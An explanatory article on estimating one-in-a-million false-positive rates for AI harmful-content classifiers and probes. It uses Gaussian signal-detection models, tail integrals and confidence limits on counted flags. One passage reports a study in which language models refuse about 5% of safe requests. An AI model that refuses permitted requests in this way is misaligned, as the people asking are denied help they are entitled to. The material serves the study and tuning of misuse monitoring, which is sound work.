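# Estimating One-in-a-Million False-Positive Rates for Harmful-Content Classifiers: When Gaussian Tail Integrals Can Be Trusted

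## Scores, thresholds and why one in a million matters

A harmful-content classifier is a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Companies that offer AI chatbots and coding agents run these classifiers on their traffic to catch people seeking help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The classifier usually gives a numerical score to each exchange, which consists of one user request and the model's reply. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system flags the exchange. Depending on the system, a flag blocks the reply, hands the conversation to a weaker model, or sends the exchange to a second classifier or a human reviewer.

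A system's false-positive rate is the share of benign exchanges it flags. Where misuse is very rare, that rate may have to be about one in a million, which is too low to measure by counting flags in a test set of a few thousand benign exchanges. Signal detection theory, the statistical theory of telling a signal from background noise, offers a way to estimate the rate from a test set of that size. The method treats the scores of benign exchanges as draws from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), fits the curve to the available scores, and computes the area under its tail beyond the threshold, which lies far above most of the scores. The estimate can be right or wrong by a factor of ten or much more, depending on the shape of the score distribution and the mix of traffic.

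### From a score to a flag

Scores come in several forms. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe, which is a small classifier that takes as its input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Their probe ends in a weighted sum, which can come out as any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula then squeezes the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1. The sum is the log-odds, or logit, of that probability:

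log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.99 has 4.6, and 0.9999 has 9.2. Scores have the same order on both scales, so a probability threshold of 0.99 flags the same exchanges as a log-odds threshold of 4.6. But near-certain scores, which crowd together just under 1 on the probability scale, are farther apart on the log-odds scale. A threshold for rare misuse usually sits among those scores, so the choice of scale matters when fitting a curve there. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built to guard Anthropic's Claude models, uses log-odds to combine two classifiers into one score, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

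Alfano and colleagues give harmful and benign text equal weight in training, so a score of 0.99 can be read as a 99% probability of harm only if half of all text is harmful. If the score is accurate under that condition, an exchange with the same score has about a one in a thousand chance of being harmful in traffic where only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful.

Another design prompts a general-purpose language model to grade the text. Alfano and colleagues tested three such models against their probe, with whole-number grades from 0 to 100. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used grades from 1 to 10 and averaged several for each item. Whole-number grades produce ties, which can make the false-positive rate hard to control. If hundreds of benign exchanges share the grade 85, lowering the threshold from 86 to 85 flags them all at once, and the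 rate may rise well above its target. Other classifiers return several scores for each text. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents one that returns 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, and uses the highest as the overall score.

Whatever form the score takes, the threshold determines both the false-positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of harmful exchanges that the system flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so reducing false alarms generally means missing more harmful exchanges. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind chose the threshold for its cyber-misuse probes by minimising a weighted sum of errors. Google DeepMind gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, reasoning that real attacks are very rare.

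### What rare misuse does to the flags

A large provider may face an imbalance far greater than ten to one. If 100 million exchanges have a base rate (the share that are harmful) of one in 100,000, then 1,000 are harmful and 99,999,000 are benign. For a classifier that detects 60% of the harmful exchanges, the table shows the number of flags and the precision (the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful) at three false-positive rates.

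| False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Benign exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | about 1,000,000 | 0.06% (one flag in 1,670) |
| 0.05% | 600 | about 50,000 | 1.2% (one flag in 84) |
| One in a million | 600 | about 100 | 86% (six flags in seven) |

At 1%, a reviewer would read more than 1,600 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. At one in a million, most of what the reviewer opens is real misuse. With base rate b, detection rate D and false-positive rate F, the general formula is:

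precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

Half of all flags are correct when F is close to b times D, here six in a million. Raising the detection rate hardly improves precision at the looser settings. Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful exchanges, precision would be only 2% at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The table makes the strictest setting look better than it would be in practice, because it keeps detection at 60% throughout, whereas a real classifier would catch fewer harmful exchanges as the threshold rose.

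How low the false-positive rate must be also depends on what happens after a flag. A lightweight first-stage classifier that only passes exchanges to a better one can tolerate many false alarms. The rate must be lower if a flag suspends an account or takes up hours of an investigator's time.

The same arithmetic applies to any mass screening for rare targets, where a careless estimate of a small probability can hide many false positives. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the example of a surveillance system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person and flags anyone with at least 15 matches to a suspicious profile. Each attribute matches by chance with probability 0.5%. The probability that 15 attributes named in advance would all match is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system counts matches on any 15 of the 1,000, so it flags 0.0226% of innocent people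 by chance, or about 226 in a city of a million.

### Why AUROC hides the region that matters

Researchers often summarize a classifier's performance with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

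AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, so it weights all false-positive rates equally. Rates below one in a million take up only a millionth of the horizontal axis, so the classifier's detection rate in that range can change the AUROC by at most 0.000001.

Two classifiers with the same AUROC can detect very different shares of harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of one in a million. Suppose the first scores 90% of harmful exchanges above every benign one and cannot tell the other 10% from benign traffic. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The second spreads harmful exchanges evenly across the top tenth of benign scores, so a harmful exchange outscores 95% of benign ones on average, and its AUROC is also 0.95. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the first classifier still detects 90% of harmful exchanges, while the second detects one in 100,000. The second would almost certainly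 miss all 1,000 harmful exchanges in the traffic above.

Real comparisons shift in the same way, though by less. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe and the three prompted language models on 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 benign ones. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962 against 0.948 to 0.957. When they measured only the part of the curve below a false-positive rate of 10%, all three language models scored higher than the probe, at 0.877 to 0.893 against 0.867. The gaps are small relative to the statistical error, so the reversal is only suggestive. The second measure is also still coarse, because rates below one in a million make up only a hundred-thousandth of its range.

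Researchers who study attacks on data privacy met this problem earlier. An attack that exposes one person in a thousand with near certainty is serious, but it barely changes an average over everyone. They therefore began to report the detection rate at fixed, low false-positive rates, such as one in a thousand and one in 100,000, and to draw the curve on logarithmic axes, which give each factor of ten the same width. Developers of misuse classifiers can do the same if they have enough benign data to plot the curve at low false-positive rates.

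### The rates that developers report

Tests commonly fix the false-positive rate at 1% or 5%, which is 10,000 or 50,000 times higher than one in a million. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds to flag at most 1% or 5% of benign sessions in their validation data, and Pramod and colleagues report detection at a false-positive rate below 10%.

Even a false-positive limit as loose as 5% can reveal large differences between classifiers. Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris Content Guard, which the AI company Reflection released with open weights in November 2026, with seven other open models on 3,195 user requests and 4,338 model responses. At its default threshold of 0.5, Iris Content Guard flagged 11.6% of the safe requests and 5.8% of the safe responses. The researchers then set each model's thresholds so that it flagged no more than 5% of safe items, separately for requests and responses.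 At those thresholds, Iris Content Guard detected 93.2% of the harmful responses but only 78.6% of the harmful requests. The next-best results were 65.7% for responses and 66.1% for requests.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, nearly tied with Iris Content Guard on requests by F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate, scoring 88.5% against 88.8%. When at most 10% of safe requests could be flagged, DeepSeek detected 87.3% of harmful requests and Iris detected 88.6%. At a 5% limit, DeepSeek's detection rate fell to 46.6%. Ovalle and colleagues attribute the drop to how the scores are distributed. Models that reason at length before a verdict tend to give verdict probabilities very near 0 or 1, so false alarms and true detections cluster together at the top, and a threshold strict enough to remove the false alarms also removes many true detections. The 5% result could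 not have been predicted from the 10% result, even though the two limits differ by a factor of only two.

Benchmarks of this kind also overstate precision. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark built to study it. In the Iris test, 46% of the requests were harmful, so at the 5% limit at least 93% of the flags on requests were correct. With the same detection and false-positive rates, about one flag in 6,400 would be correct in traffic with one harmful request in 100,000. That figure is somewhat pessimistic, since the safe requests in the test include deliberate borderline cases that ordinary users seldom write.

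In the Gemini work, the false-positive rate varied widely with the choice of benign text. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts, 1.23% of very long ones, and 6.7% of short benign questions about cybersecurity.

Figures from live traffic are lower. Anthropic's first system of this type, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for its successor, which is 500 times one in a million, and 0.036% for a more expensive variant. These are flag rates, the share of all traffic flagged, whether benign or harmful. When harmful exchanges are rare, the flag rate is approximately an upper bound on the false-positive rate.

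Public figures for later systems are less precise. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the safeguards deliberately broad and reported only that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so the rate per exchange may be far lower. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in the biology queries that the system diverts to a less capable model. Because this figure is relative, it doesn't give the false-positive rate.

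None of the test sets was large enough to confirm a false-positive rate of one in a million. The Iris benchmark has 1,716 safe requests, so a single false flag gives a rate of 0.06%, nearly 600 times too high. Even zero false flags would not confirm the rate. At their stricter setting, the three language models that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 benign coding sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for that result still extends to 0.12%.

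## The Gaussian model and its error integrals

Signal detection theory began with radar. Echoes on a radar screen vary in strength even when the sky is empty, so an operator has to decide how strong an echo must be before it counts as an aircraft. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published a mathematical treatment of the problem in 1954. That same year, the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied similar reasoning to people trying to see faint lights. Swets had borrowed the idea from radar experts of the Second World War, according to *John Swets*, a profile by the Association for Psychological Science. Swets, Branneman and colleagues later set out to extend the theory from simple sights and sounds to complex signals and repeated observations in an MIT progress report, *Signal Detection by Human Observers*. David Green and Swets wrote the standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and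 Psychophysics*, in 1966.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the Gaussian curve's much earlier use in psychology to Gustav Fechner. In 1860, he considered people comparing two nearly equal weights, such as 20 and 18 grams, and sometimes feeling that the lighter one is heavier. Fechner treated each sensation as a true value plus a random Gaussian error, so he could calculate the distance between the two sensations, in standard deviations, from the share of wrong answers. Link (1994), in *Rediscovering the Past*, credits Fechner with the first use of Gaussian error to explain human discrimination. Signal detection theory later added the observer's bias towards one answer or the other.

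Fechner used the Gaussian model to calculate a distance from an error rate. The developer of a misuse classifier does the reverse, estimating a distance from a modest test set and using it to calculate an error rate too small to observe. The difference matters because a Gaussian curve that fits error rates of 5% or 20% may still be badly wrong at one in a million.

### Two curves and a tail integral

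In the simplest version of the model, the scores of benign exchanges follow one Gaussian curve and the scores of harmful exchanges follow another with the same standard deviation and a higher mean. Subtracting the benign mean from every score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the benign scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The harmful scores then have a mean of d′ (d-prime), the distance between the two means in standard deviations.

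The share of a standard Gaussian that lies above a point z is the tail integral:

Q(z) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ e^(−t²/2) dt, from t = z to infinity

For a threshold x on the standardized scale, the two rates are:

false-positive rate F = Q(x)

detection rate D = Q(x − d′)

Q shrinks by a larger factor with each unit increase in z. It is 16% at z = 1, 2.3% at 2, 0.13% at 3 and 0.003% at 4, and it reaches one in a million at 4.753. Near that point, moving the threshold by a tenth of a standard deviation changes the false-positive rate by a factor of about 1.6.

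Suppose a classifier's log-odds for benign exchanges follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The threshold for one false positive in a million is −6 + 4.753 × 1.5 = 1.13, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76. The calculation doesn't require any benign exchange to have scored that high. Among 1,000 benign scores from this distribution, the highest would typically lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, at a probability of about 0.24, and the model extrapolates from there to the threshold.

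To estimate d′ from observed rates, the analyst converts each rate back into a distance. Let z(p) be the point below which a share p of the standard Gaussian lies, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(D) − z(F)

In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people take a memory test that mixes faces they have studied with new ones. The first recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The second recognizes 98% of the old faces but wrongly claims to know half of the new ones. The first person is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, yet d′ is 2 for both. They tell old faces from new equally well and differ only in how familiar a face must seem before they answer "old". Psychologists call this required level of familiarity the criterion, and it corresponds to a classifier's threshold.

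The table gives the detection rates that the equal-variance model predicts at three false-positive rates, together with the AUROC, which equals 1 − Q(d′/√2).

| d′ | AUROC | Detection at 1% | Detection at one in 1,000 | Detection at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 46% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 99.6% | 97% | 60% |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 89% |

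A d′ of 5 would be exceptional in most fields. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns list published values: 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 2.0 for the PSA test for prostate cancer and up to 2.7 for polygraphs. They note that values of 3 or more are rare. They wanted to identify low-risk airline passengers for quicker screening, and plotted the share of these passengers that a risk score would miss when the rate of wrongly cleared passengers was held at levels from one in ten down to one in a million. Even at d′ = 2, holding that rate to 1% meant missing 62% of low-risk passengers.

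Misuse classifiers do somewhat better on their published benchmarks than most of these tests. The cyber-misuse probe of Alfano and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.962, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.5. Iris Content Guard's detection rates at a 5% false-positive limit correspond to a d′ of 2.4 for requests and 3.1 for responses. For these values, the equal-variance model still predicts a detection rate of only 1% to 5% at a false-positive rate of one in a million. This prediction may be too low for live traffic, which contains a smaller share of borderline requests than the benchmarks do.

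### Where the best threshold lies

The best setting for the threshold depends on how common misuse is and what each error costs. Let π be the base rate. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a benign exchange, compared with letting it pass, and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful exchange, compared with flagging it. For an exchange with score x, flagging is the better choice when the expected cost of letting it pass is the greater:

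C_FN × P(harmful | x) > C_FP × P(benign | x)

Bayes' rule turns each of these probabilities into a base rate multiplied by the height of the matching curve at x. Writing f_H for the harmful curve and f_B for the benign one, the condition becomes:

f_H(x) / f_B(x) > (1 − π)C_FP / (πC_FN)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the score is for a harmful exchange than for a benign one. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means d′ and 0, it equals e^(d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the Bayes-optimal threshold:

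x* = d′/2 + ln[(1 − π)C_FP / (πC_FN)] / d′

If misuse made up half of all traffic and both errors were equally harmful, the logarithm would be zero and the threshold would sit midway between the two means. The threshold rises as misuse becomes rarer and falls as misses become more harmful. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same rule for a general table of payoffs and shows that the effects of base rate and error severity add. Both effects apply in airport baggage screening, where bombs are extremely rare and missing one is catastrophic.

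If d′ = 5, the base rate is one in 100,000, and false positives and misses are weighted equally, the logarithm is 11.51, so x* = 2.5 + 11.51/5 = 4.80. At that threshold the false-positive rate is 7.8 in ten million and the detection rate is 58%. In 100 million exchanges, the classifier would flag 578 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 78 benign ones, for a precision of 88%.

Suppose the benign scores have a heavier tail than the Gaussian, so that the true false-positive rate at 4.80 is 40 times higher. The classifier still catches the same 578 harmful exchanges but also flags about 3,130 benign ones, and precision falls to about 16%. A test set of a few thousand benign exchanges would probably contain no false positives whether the tail was Gaussian or heavier.

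Treating a miss and a false positive as equally bad is a strong assumption when the harm could be a biological weapon. The next table keeps d′ = 5 and the same base rate but varies how bad a miss is relative to a false positive.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Optimal threshold | False positives per million | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.80 | 0.78 | 58% | 88% |
| 10 | 4.34 | 7.1 | 74% | 51% |
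| 100 | 3.88 | 52 | 87% | 14% |

A target false-positive rate of about one in a million therefore suits severe responses such as account suspension. For a first-stage classifier, a miss may well be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the best rate is then closer to one in 20,000.

Because the formula divides the logarithm by d′, the optimal threshold is high for weak classifiers. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the threshold rises to 5.34 at d′ = 3, and the system detects about 1% of harmful exchanges. At d′ = 2 it detects about one in a million, so the policy that minimizes expected loss is in effect to switch the classifier off.

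The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio there (*Statistical Decision Theory + Signal Detection Theory*, NYU lecture slides, 2024). In the case above where both errors are equally bad, the best operating point is where that slope is 100,000. That part of the curve is so steep and so close to the left-hand axis that no ordinary plot would show it.

Getting the threshold right matters more as classifiers improve. Scurich and colleagues calculated the average loss from errors as the threshold moves away from its best position, for d′ between 0.5 and 3, and found that the loss rises more steeply when d′ is higher. Landy reports that when signals become rare or payoffs unequal, human observers usually shift their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. One proposed explanation is that their thresholds are optimal for noise that isn't Gaussian, such as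 Laplace noise, whose tails shrink more slowly.

### When the two spreads differ

Nothing guarantees that harmful and benign scores are equally spread out. Let the harmful curve have mean m and standard deviation s, with the benign curve still at mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The false-positive rate is still Q(x), but the detection rate becomes Q((x − m)/s), and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio becomes:

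x²/2 − (x − m)²/(2s²) − ln s

This expression is quadratic in x, so it can cross the required level at two points. If harmful scores are more spread out than harmless ones (s above 1), very high and very low scores are both more likely to come from harmful exchanges, and the optimal rule flags scores above an upper cut-off or below a lower one. The lower cut-off usually does not matter when the curves are far apart. With m = 5.10, s = 1.5, equal costs and a base rate of one in 100,000, the cut-offs are 4.88 and −13.04, and practically no exchange of either kind scores below −13.

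If harmful scores are less spread out than benign ones, the benign curve rises above the harmful one again at the highest scores, so the optimal rule flags only a band of scores. With m = 3.16 and s = 0.5, the likelihood ratio peaks at about 1,570, at a score of 4.2. At this base rate, flagging requires a ratio of 100,000 if both kinds of error count equally, so the best policy would be to flag nothing, even though the classifier has an AUROC of 0.998.

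The ratio of the spreads is hard to see in the usual summary statistics. The three classifiers in this table have the same AUROC and detect nearly the same share of harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Harmful standard deviation (benign = 1) | Difference in means | AUROC | Detection at 1% | Detection at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 0.998 | 95% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.998 | 95% | 23% |
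| 1.5 | 5.10 | 0.998 | 97% | 59% |

When the two classes have unequal spreads, they share no common standard deviation to divide by, so d′ can be generalized in several ways. The index d′a divides the difference in means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, and the AUROC equals 1 − Q(d′a/√2) whatever the spreads. The index d′e divides the difference by the average of the two standard deviations instead. The Bayes discriminability index, d′b, is based on the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve if both classes were equally common. It is the d′ of two equal-variance Gaussians that would give the same error rate.

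For single scores, d′a ≤ d′e ≤ d′b. When one spread is far larger than the other, d′a can be almost 30% smaller than d′b. In the extreme case, where the two curves have the same mean but different spreads, d′a and d′e are both zero, but d′b is positive because a rule with two cut-offs could still partly separate the classes.

No choice among the indices d′a, d′e and d′b helps with rare false positives. Their values are 4.00, 4.08 and 4.10 for the classifier with s = 1.5, and 4.00, 4.22 and 4.27 for the one with s = 0.5. Yet at a false-positive rate of one in a million, one classifier detects more than 800 times as many harmful exchanges as the other. The indices do not reflect this difference because they describe how much the two curves overlap in the middle, where most errors occur.

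A better diagnostic is to convert both axes of the ROC curve with the z function. If both sets of scores are Gaussian, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the benign standard deviation divided by the harmful one. In Landy's example, the signal has three times the spread of the noise. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation of the noise raises it by only a third of a standard deviation of the signal, so the slope is 1/3.

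Two published operating points are enough for a rough check of the Gaussian model. In the Iris benchmark, the drop in detection of harmful requests between the 10% and 5% false-positive limits gives a slope of about 1.1 for Iris Content Guard, close to the equal-variance model's slope of 1, and 3.4 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's clustered scores are probably not Gaussian, so its actual false-positive rate at the stricter setting was probably well under the 5% limit. If its scores were Gaussian, a slope of 3.4 would mean that its benign scores were more than three times as spread out as its harmful ones.

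### Computing the integrals

For a single score, software evaluates Q almost exactly. The one common mistake is to compute it as 1 minus the area below z. In double-precision arithmetic that subtraction returns exactly zero once z exceeds about 8.3, and in the single precision common in machine learning it fails at around 5.4. Statistics packages avoid the problem with a separate function for the upper tail. Q can also be approximated by hand by dividing the height of the curve at z by z, which gives 1.04 in a million at z = 4.753, an error of 4%.

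Error rates are harder to calculate when a classifier uses several scores at once. Iris Content Guard flags on the highest of its 14 category scores, so a benign exchange goes unflagged only if all 14 are below the threshold. If the 14 scores followed a joint Gaussian distribution, the false-positive rate would be the probability outside a region with 14 flat sides. No general formula exists for such integrals. The same difficulty arises with the optimal boundary between two multi-dimensional Gaussians with different spreads, because that boundary is curved.

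An open-source Matlab toolbox offers two ways to compute these probabilities. One, the generalized chi-square method, applies when a quadratic function of the scores defines the boundary, as it does for the optimal rule between two Gaussians. A quadratic function of Gaussian variables follows a generalized chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a weighted sum of squared Gaussian terms, sometimes with a plain Gaussian term added. The method therefore reduces an integral over many dimensions to the tail probability of a single variable.

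The ray-trace method handles boundaries of almost any shape. It rescales the space so that the Gaussian is equally spread in every direction, then sends out rays from the centre and finds where each ray crosses the boundary. The probability along each stretch of a ray has an exact formula, so only the sum over all directions has to be computed numerically. Users can also join or intersect regions, as a rule such as "flag if any category exceeds its threshold" requires.

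The toolbox's developers tested both methods against plain random sampling on two three-dimensional Gaussians with equal spreads, for which d′ is known exactly. They moved the Gaussians steadily apart, and at each distance they computed the best classifier's error rate and converted it into an estimate of d′. Random sampling used 100 million draws and took about 40 seconds, roughly as long as the ray-trace method, while the chi-square method was very fast.

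Sampling failed beyond a d′ of about 10, where none of the 100 million draws landed on the wrong side of the boundary. The threshold in this test is midway between the means, so d′ = 10 corresponds to an error rate of about three in ten million. The two integration methods stayed accurate to within rounding error up to a d′ of about 75, where the error rate is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest normal double-precision number. Computing a one-in-a-million Gaussian tail is therefore a solved problem, since these methods remain accurate for rates some 300 orders of magnitude smaller. Whether the classifier's scores follow the assumed Gaussian is still uncertain.

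The developers also offer a test of that assumption. It compares the numbers of hits and false alarms that the real data and the fitted Gaussians would each produce in an experiment of limited size. They argue that formal tests of normality are stricter than necessary, since the model only needs to predict the outcomes of the experiment at hand. The comparison is uninformative when two classes are so far apart that neither the data nor the model yields any errors, so the test moves the boundary across the space into regions where errors are common. The analyst then looks for boundaries at which the two bands of predicted counts no longer overlap.

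In one application, people had to detect camouflaged objects, and the developers summarized each image by six features of the object's edge. With 100 trials, the hit rate in the real data differed only marginally from the Gaussian prediction, and the developers accepted the model.

That conclusion is reasonable for an experiment with 100 trials, a typical size in the study of perception, but it does not extend to a false-positive rate of one in a million. The probability that 100 benign trials produce no false alarm is 99.99% if the true rate is one in a million, and 99.6% if it is 40 times higher. The two bands would therefore almost coincide at the threshold for that rate. Sweeping the boundary towards the middle of the curves produces more errors to compare, but it tests the Gaussian where its shape is easiest to match.

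### Language models as signal detectors

Two studies from 2026 apply the theory to language models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) examines whether system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, help a model tell safe requests from unsafe ones or just make it more likely to refuse. The study treats an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as a "yes". Thirteen models answered requests under 72 system prompts, which covered eight kinds of instruction at three levels of clarity.

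Averaged over prompts, d′ ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 2.88. The prompts had little effect on it. As instructions went from vague to explicit to explicit with a fallback rule, average d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, and the differences were not statistically significant. The criterion moved much more. Gupta and Tanwisuth measure it from the midpoint between the two curves:

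c = −½[z(D) + z(F)]

On this scale the threshold lies at d′/2 + c, and a lower c means more refusals. Average c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36 as the instructions became clearer. It was 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 for prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models had a lower c with the prompts that stressed refusing.

These values correspond to frequent errors. A d′ of 2.4 with c between 0.36 and 0.51 implies that a model refuses about 5% of safe requests. The optimal threshold of 4.80 in the example with rare misuse has a c of 2.30, far outside the range in the study. If Gemini's d′ of 4.08 is accurate, the equal-variance model would predict 25% detection at one false refusal in a million. The data cannot support that extrapolation, because ten of the models were tested on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests, and the three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests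 in total.

With samples that small, the estimate of d′ depends heavily on a correction for zero error counts. A model that never refuses a safe request has an observed false-positive rate of zero, which makes z infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth use the standard remedy of adding half an error to the count and one trial to the total. The corrected d′ for a perfect record then depends only on the number of trials: it is 3.6 for 8 unsafe and 20 safe trials, and 5.3 for ten times as many. Running the same few requests under many prompts increases the number of trials without adding new kinds of request.

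Labelling errors also limit how small an error rate can be measured. An automatic judge sorted each response into one of six categories, and a human rater who checked 105 responses from the frontier models agreed with it on 72. Most of the disagreements concerned partial, safe forms of help. Labels of this quality can support comparisons between error rates of several percent, but at a rate of one in a million, mislabelled responses would far outnumber the real errors.

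*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) dropped the assumption of equal spreads. In 168,000 trials, three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered factual questions at seven temperature settings, which control how random the output is. The signal is a correct answer, the noise is an incorrect one, and the score is the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. Researchers can observe this score directly, as they can a misuse classifier's score but not a human observer's sensations.

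Raising the temperature changed both the criterion and discrimination, although Cacioli had expected it to change only the criterion. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, c rose from about −2.9 to as high as −1.4, and the AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15. Accuracy fell as temperature rose, so greater knowledge does not explain the higher AUROC. Higher temperatures changed the answers themselves and spread out their log-probabilities.

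The slope of the z-transformed ROC curve ranged from 0.52 to 0.65 for the two instruction-tuned models and was close to 0.8 for the untuned one, so the scores of correct answers varied more than those of incorrect ones in every condition. On trivia questions at a temperature of 1, d′a was 1.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.97 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.45 for the untuned Llama-3-8B. The Mistral figure depended on how the scores were binned. When Cacioli used bins with equal numbers of answers instead of bins of equal width, Mistral's d′a fell to between 1.45 and 1.59 across the temperature settings.

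The same data give some reason to doubt the Gaussian shape. If both distributions were Gaussian, the slope of the line would equal the ratio of standard deviations from the fitted model. Both were 0.57 for Mistral on the trivia questions, but for Llama-3-8B-Instruct they were 0.63 and 0.88. Cacioli attributes the gap to some departure from the Gaussian in the instruction-trained models, but the gap was larger for the untuned Llama, at 0.78 and 1.17. One of those figures is below 1 and the other above, so they differ on which set of scores is more spread out. Marking errors may explain part of the gap, because a human check found that the automatic scoring had rejected 30% of the correct answers, which then counted as noise.

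The untuned Llama answered 59% of the trivia questions correctly at the lowest temperature and 34% at the highest, so the study again had plenty of errors, tens of thousands of them, for fitting the middle of the noise curve. The slopes it found would make a large difference at much lower false-positive rates. Consider a classifier that detects 90% of harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 1%. Extending its line to a false-positive rate of one in a million predicts a detection rate of 13% if the slope is 1 and 43% if the slope is 0.6. Both predictions assume that the line stays straight across a range where neither study has any data.

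## Counting false positives compared with fitting a curve

A developer can estimate the false-positive rate by running the classifier on benign exchanges and counting the flags. The estimate is unbiased whatever the distribution of scores, but showing that a rate is no higher than one in a million takes about 3 million benign exchanges, and measuring a rate that low to within 30% takes about 30 million. If the scores are Gaussian, fitting a Gaussian curve to 10,000 of them is as precise as counting flags over 33 million exchanges.

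### What a count can show

Suppose a classifier flags none of n benign exchanges. If its false-positive rate is p and the exchanges are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a limit of one in a million, the exact formula gives n = 2,995,731. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, replaces the 3 with 2.3 for 90% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%.

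According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that no trial participant suffered, and regulators require it. The article warns that the rule can overstate how often these side effects occur, because 3/n is an upper limit and not an estimate. Similarly, if a classifier flags none of 3,000 benign exchanges, the rule gives a limit of one in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a billion.

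A classifier also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing the test. If its true rate is one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million benign exchanges without a flag. The chance rises to 37% at a true rate of one in 3 million, and to 74% at one in 10 million. A single flag raises the sample needed for the same limit to 4.7 million, and two flags raise it to 6.3 million.

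Once there are flags to count, the usual choice is the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval. Its upper end is the rate at which the probability of getting the observed count or lower is 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which the probability of getting the observed count or higher is 2.5%. The table gives the interval for samples with an observed rate of exactly one in a million.

| Benign exchanges | False positives | 95% interval, per million |
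|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 million | 3 | 0.21 to 2.9 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.48 to 1.8 |
| 30 million | 30 | 0.67 to 1.4 |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.81 to 1.2 |

With no flags, the interval with 2.5% in each tail has an upper end of 3.7/n, slightly above the 3/n given by the rule of three. The simpler textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless in that case because the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width.

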